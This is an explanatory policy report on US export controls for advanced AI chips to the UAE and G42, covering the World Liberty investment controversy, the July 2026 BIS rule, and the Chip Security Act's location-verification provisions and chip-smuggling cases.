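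Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. The Senate Banking Democrats' staff report of June 2026, which relies largely on press investigations, puts the immediate payments at at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the Witkoffs. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. Later that year MGX, an investment fund that Tahnoon also chairs, used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that the promise to treat MGX's applications favourably takes up one sentence of a 17-page rule.

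The public learned of the 49 per cent stake only in January 2026, from the *Wall Street Journal*. Warren's staff then listed ten policy actions that had benefited the UAE since the investment and argued that they raised the possibility of "pay to play". The list includes the preliminary chip agreement and the November licence, but also G42's own announcement of its monitoring plans, which was not an administration decision.

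The sequence is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Tahnoon bought the chips with the investment. Nine months after the deal, the administration was reportedly licensing American companies in the UAE while G42 waited. G42 later got a licence for about a third of the annual number of chips it had wanted. Helberg told Democrats at the February hearing that they were assuming the UAE had received technology it couldn't otherwise have had, when the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway.

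His answer explains the November licences better than the later July rule, which gave the UAE a status that Saudi Arabia and Israel didn't get. By then the UAE had helped the United States in a war, which could also explain the rule. Either way, there is a conflict of interest, because the president's family took money from the chairman of a company whose access to chips the president's officials control. Those officials' assurances about G42 are therefore worth less without evidence that others can check.

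### The missing evidence for the rule

Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California and Gregory Meeks, asked for that evidence in a letter to Lutnick on 19 August, which the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) published. They asked how the UAE had changed its conduct, especially towards China, to justify the upgrade. They also asked whether the White House had requested the upgrade, whether the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had agreed, and whether Lutnick had discussed the controls with World Liberty or the president's family. They requested answers by 2 September, along with the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion.

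The letter has weak points. It described countries in the UAE's old groups as subject to American arms embargoes, but the State Department had approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE in May 2025. It also criticised Commerce for not showing that the UAE had "fully cut off" technology cooperation with China, but South Korean and European companies do technology business in China too, and their countries are in the same favoured group. The request for the interagency record is much harder to dismiss, since the record would show whether the officials who study diversion supported the change.

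Kessler had already faced some of these questions at a House Foreign Affairs hearing on 15 July. He testified that he had not discussed the UAE controls with World Liberty or the Trump family but, according to the letter, did not say whether Lutnick had. The hearing was mainly about his budget. According to Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler wanted 147 per cent more for BIS's enforcement unit. Members complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and he replied that penalties had risen 18-fold between 2024 and 2025.

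The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) contrasted G42's new access with Kessler's complaint that enforcement was understaffed. Without a licence requirement, BIS can't use a licence to make a buyer accept conditions before anything ships, so it depends more on investigators to catch violations afterwards. BIS expects the rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, which would do little to relieve its staff, but a single one of those applications could cover tens of thousands of chips.

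As the Just Security article points out, the rule also removed limits on Chinese remote access, because BIS had imposed them through licences that new shipments no longer need. The article also predicts that model weights will be harder to protect, since the government now has less information about the data centres and less legal authority over them.

### The administration's case

The administration first argues that the UAE has earned better treatment as a military partner. The United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE has also suffered for that alignment, since Iran has attacked data centres on its territory. By taking such risks for Washington, it has shown that its interest in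 the relationship is more than commercial. But a country can oppose Iran and still keep close ties with China.

BIS also relies on the UAE's promises and record on diversion. It wrote in the rule that the UAE was a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and that an American export control officer in the country works with local authorities against smuggling networks. Helberg told the House that the government had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the Emiratis had taken "verifiable steps" when Washington raised concerns about China. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42's Chinese ties were over. Officials with access to intelligence may have good evidence for these claims, but they have not released it. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the July upgrade.

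Part of the economic case is easier to verify. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States and, according to BIS, has reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. Helberg credited Emirati money with helping to revive the chip companies GlobalFoundries and Cerebras. The embassy says Emirati investors have also put money into Anthropic and xAI, and that Core42 is tripling its data centre capacity in the United States. American chip companies also gain sales, as Freifeld pointed out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Although none of this stops a Chinese customer from using a computer in Abu Dhabi, it gives the UAE more to lose, since Washington could freeze or restrict Emirati assets in America if it found a serious breach.

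In July, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Closer ties could make it easier for American officials to get information from Core42. But the rule no longer makes that cooperation a condition of each sale, so it depends more on Core42's goodwill and its wish to keep its approval after April.

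### Whether refusal would hand the market to Huawei

Supporters of the sales also argue that if American companies stay out of the Gulf, Chinese ones will take their place. David Scott argued at a U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council dinner in June 2026 that a country wins the AI race by spreading its technology until everyone uses it and finds it hard to switch. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, contends that broad export controls had already given China influence over AI in the Middle East, and that Chinese systems there could help Beijing conduct surveillance.

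Some evidence supports this. *Trump's AI thaw*, a study from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that after the Biden administration restricted chip sales to the Gulf in late 2023, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. But it also describes Gulf projects stalling and officials complaining because they preferred American technology. If Huawei could have supplied equally good chips at the same scale, the Gulf states would have had less reason to wait. China's shortage of comparable chips makes a complete replacement unlikely for now, though a ministry that wants a chatbot or a camera network may not need the best chips.

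G42 is the best example of American technology displacing Huawei, but its case supports conditional sales more than unconditional ones. G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment while it still needed Washington's permission to buy large numbers of chips. The restrictions didn't drive it back to Huawei, because it expected them to ease if it cooperated. The danger of pushing G42 towards Huawei is a reason not to blacklist the company, but it doesn't justify the administration's decision to give up licence conditions in July.

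The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University describes the Trump policy as a gamble that the revenue and innovation from competing with Chinese companies will outweigh the increased risk of losing technology. The gamble looks better where Chinese suppliers have a competitive product. The UAE has few alternatives to American chips for the large clusters that G42 wants, so Washington could probably have asked for more.

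### Whether American ownership gives control

The 2025 framework was meant to reserve four fifths of the chips for American companies, and the July rule anticipates G42 becoming an American company. Both rely on an American owner or operator to keep Chinese users out.

An American operator makes enforcement easier. Microsoft has staff and assets in the United States, Congress can summon its executives, and losing the government's trust would hurt it far more than losing a Gulf customer. It can also refuse customers and keep records of their use. But it may not recognise a Chinese company behind a foreign subsidiary, and the Emirati state still has power over its local employees and the building. American ownership also doesn't protect a site from attack. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE went offline in early March, during the war, and were still offline when Just Security published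 its analysis in August.

The case for an American-owned G42 is weaker while the details remain unsettled. American investors could own 51 per cent of the shares and leave Tahnoon as chairman, Xiao as chief executive and the same engineers in charge of the computers. Microsoft and Silver Lake already hold stakes, and Microsoft's president was to join the board, yet BIS evidently didn't regard that as enough. For a real change of control, American owners would need the power to replace the management, inspect customer records and overrule the Emirati government inside a company central to its national AI plan. Abu Dhabi seems unlikely to agree to the last of these.

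An American headquarters would still give Washington some legal authority over the parent company, and the Just Security article accepts that majority American ownership would give it greater oversight. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends formal governance and oversight for the Gulf projects as a group, rather than separate terms for each deal. BIS could make such terms a condition of G42's approval after 6 April 2027, when the company will need either a new corporate structure or another favourable decision. If BIS accepts a change of shareholders alone, it will lose its best remaining chance to set those terms.

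## The Chip Security Act and what location checks can show

Since July 2026, BIS has had no licence it can use to make G42 account for its chips. The Chip Security Act would create a similar duty by law for advanced AI chips sent to any foreign country. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. Its supporters include Moolenaar and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist. Congress may pass a looser version of the bill this month as part of the NDAA.

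### What the bill requires

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act as an NDAA amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It covers export-controlled AI processors, and computers containing them, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors, most network switches and any chip inside the United States.

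The Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. The Secretary must first study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and propose rules within 270.

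The Secretary also chooses the method, which can differ by region and by company. It can be a periodic audit or inventory at the data centre, or a statement from an American company, or from a company the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. It can also be a timed network check, or anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Commerce could therefore comply without electronically testing any chip's location. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Moolenaar praised the bill for "implementing location verification", which the bill permits but does not require.

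The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), did require it.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Method | Location verification on every covered chip | Audits, company statements, network checks or other methods |
| What to detect | A chip away from its approved location | Illegal diversion to a destination of concern |
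| Reports to BIS | Compulsory on credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Optional for Commerce to require, when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion |

Most of the loosening came early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated two months after the bill's introduction, already had the one-year deadline and the audits but still made the reports compulsory. Huizenga has said the bill benefited from technical help from the administration and feedback from industry. The June text also lets the Secretary waive any requirement that would place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness. The Secretary must first consult three other departments and give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

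### How a timed network check works

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signed number, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance.

The reply time sets a limit on the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

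greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so the round trip takes at least 60 milliseconds. A smuggler there can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive any sooner.

A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is not in Shenzhen, but it does not identify the building the chip is in. The area within 1,000 km of Abu Dhabi includes Dubai, Doha, Riyadh and much of southern Iran. More servers in different places or a stricter time limit would narrow the area, though ordinary network delays make very strict limits impractical. The right limit also depends on which country it is meant to exclude. China's western border is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, so a 60-millisecond limit would exclude Shenzhen but not a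 data centre in Xinjiang. A 20-millisecond limit would exclude all of China.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because congestion or a roundabout cable route can delay the reply from a chip that has never moved. No reply at all could mean a fault, a power cut, a server still in its box or a chip running in China behind a firewall. Most smuggled chips would probably not reply, so the check is useful only if somebody has to explain missing replies. This matters because the June text makes reporting optional.

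The method also depends on the key staying secret. If a smuggler could extract it, a small device in Abu Dhabi could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Good hardware security makes extracting keys difficult, especially from thousands of chips, but the timing itself does not protect against it.

### The evidence of smuggling

In May 2025, days after travelling to the Middle East with Trump's delegation, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Fortune reported that he also pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build the machines and sell them on (*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in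 bruising Senate grilling*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Prosecutors had been bringing cases for some time. In the largest, a March 2026 indictment over servers made by the Californian company Super Micro, they charged one of the company's co-founders and two other people. The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware and used fake servers, according to a headline in Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*. The alleged use of fake servers is relevant to the bill because an auditor who only counts servers could mistake fake ones for real ones.

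Smaller cases have progressed further. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some of them to China. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments that included 400 older Nvidia chips, which allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Thailand.

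Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, may turn out to be a bigger case than any of these. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts its contracts at $13.3 billion, but that is its total business, and nobody has published a figure for how much it diverted, if anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let its staff inspect some boxed servers during a site visit. A network check would have revealed nothing about those servers because they were switched off, whereas the attempted inspection gave Nvidia a reason for suspicion even though it was refused.

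None of these cases went through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported in January 2025, citing one unnamed source, that smuggling to China had been traced back to the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, but the source gave no quantities and named no company. The public evidence shows that diversion is a large problem and has mostly involved South-East Asian intermediaries. It doesn't show that G42 or Humain has diverted anything, but G42's advanced chips began arriving only in 2026, so its clean record with them is short.

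### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

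Foster has an interest in the bill, so his recollection alone would not be enough evidence. But independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia had already built much of the necessary technology into its chips, and Nvidia has since used some of it in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it announced in December 2025. Nvidia at first would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The tool now covers more than 100,000 processors and estimates their location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Huang listed it in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), among Nvidia's measures to "detect and prevent chip smuggling". It is therefore hard to argue that timed checks are infeasible, though no one has yet shown that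 the tool works against a determined smuggler.

The security objection is stronger. Software that reports from inside a data centre gives hackers one more thing to attack, and foreign customers may suspect that Washington could use it to spy on them or shut them down. Nvidia publicly rejected "kill switches" and "backdoors" in August 2025. Foster at first wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the June text drops that idea. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to a chip or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. FDD Action (2026), which lobbied for the bill, cited its protection of chips' functionality as a merit. A signed reply to a random number also reveals little about a customer's work, so a narrow design could address most of the security concern.

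Critics also worry about cost and lost sales. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to keep such measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the chip industry. The June text requires Commerce to analyse the costs before it writes the rules, and a software check on existing chips should be cheap compared with the chips themselves. But audits need staff, and BIS already complains that it has too few investigators.

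The opposite complaint is that the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that its deadlines are too long and that its "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knows the date of an audit can move or replace hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman accepts that the deadlines are upper limits. Commerce could act sooner and order surprise visits, but the bill does not require it to do either, and the fake servers in the Super Micro case suggest that smugglers already prepare for inspections.

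### The bill applied to G42

The June text would cover G42's chips even though they no longer need a licence, because the requirement applies to exports in general, not only licensed ones. The 2025 bill was less clear on this point. Its duty to report applied to anyone with "a license or other authorization", and lawyers could have argued over whether a seller using G42's exemption had either.

G42's obligations are much less certain. The Secretary could require random network checks and surprise audits in Abu Dhabi, or could accept written statements. A company with its headquarters in the United States can make those statements itself if the Secretary finds that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. BIS wants G42 to become an American company by April 2027. If G42 moves its headquarters, it might be allowed to vouch for its own chips, even though Congress wrote the law partly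 to avoid relying on such assurances. G42 could also vouch for them as a foreign company if the Secretary judged it reliable.

The text also does little to cover transfers inside the Gulf. If someone moved G42's chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Dubai, the chips would not have reached a destination of concern unless the Secretary had listed the UAE as one. The 2025 bill would have required a report that the wrong user had them. Other export rules might still forbid the transfer, but a mechanism built only to detect chips in embargoed countries could miss it.

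A location check, however good, would detect neither remote access nor the theft of model weights, because both leave the chips where they are. If a Shanghai company rented processors from Core42, the check would still show them in Abu Dhabi. Scott told the December hearing about reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix. The 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification", meaning ways to check what kind of computing a chip is doing. Such methods might have revealed a large training run, though not who had ordered it. The June text no longer mentions workload verification.

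BIS addressed remote access in a separate rule of 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to verify the location* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the rule as applying to South-East Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which suggests that it does not cover the UAE. But Nvidia plans to implement the rule for servers worldwide. It will also require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States. Core42 seems to be one. If so, Nvidia may soon require more of G42 than BIS does, at least until Nvidia changes its policy.

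Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also have a bill on cloud access to chips. A statute would be harder to undo than a rule, and BIS can remove conditions on the UAE quickly, as it did in July.

### The chip measures in the defence bill

Huizenga first tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the NDAA in 2025, through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but the act did not become law that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker *HR-3447-119*. The looser text probably made a unanimous vote easier to get.

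In July the bill's supporters arranged to add it to the Senate's NDAA along with two others, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

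Scott had not publicly supported the three measures until 3 December, the day Huang testified. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was also the last approval the measures needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Banks, in remarks his office released on 6 December, described export controls as "baked into" the bill and urged the Senate to pass it without delay.

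Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. If the final version keeps the June deadline and Trump signs it this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to implement the requirement. G42 can buy chips without a licence or a cap until at least 6 April 2027. The bill would let Commerce check the location of chips delivered before its rules take effect, but would not clearly require such checks.
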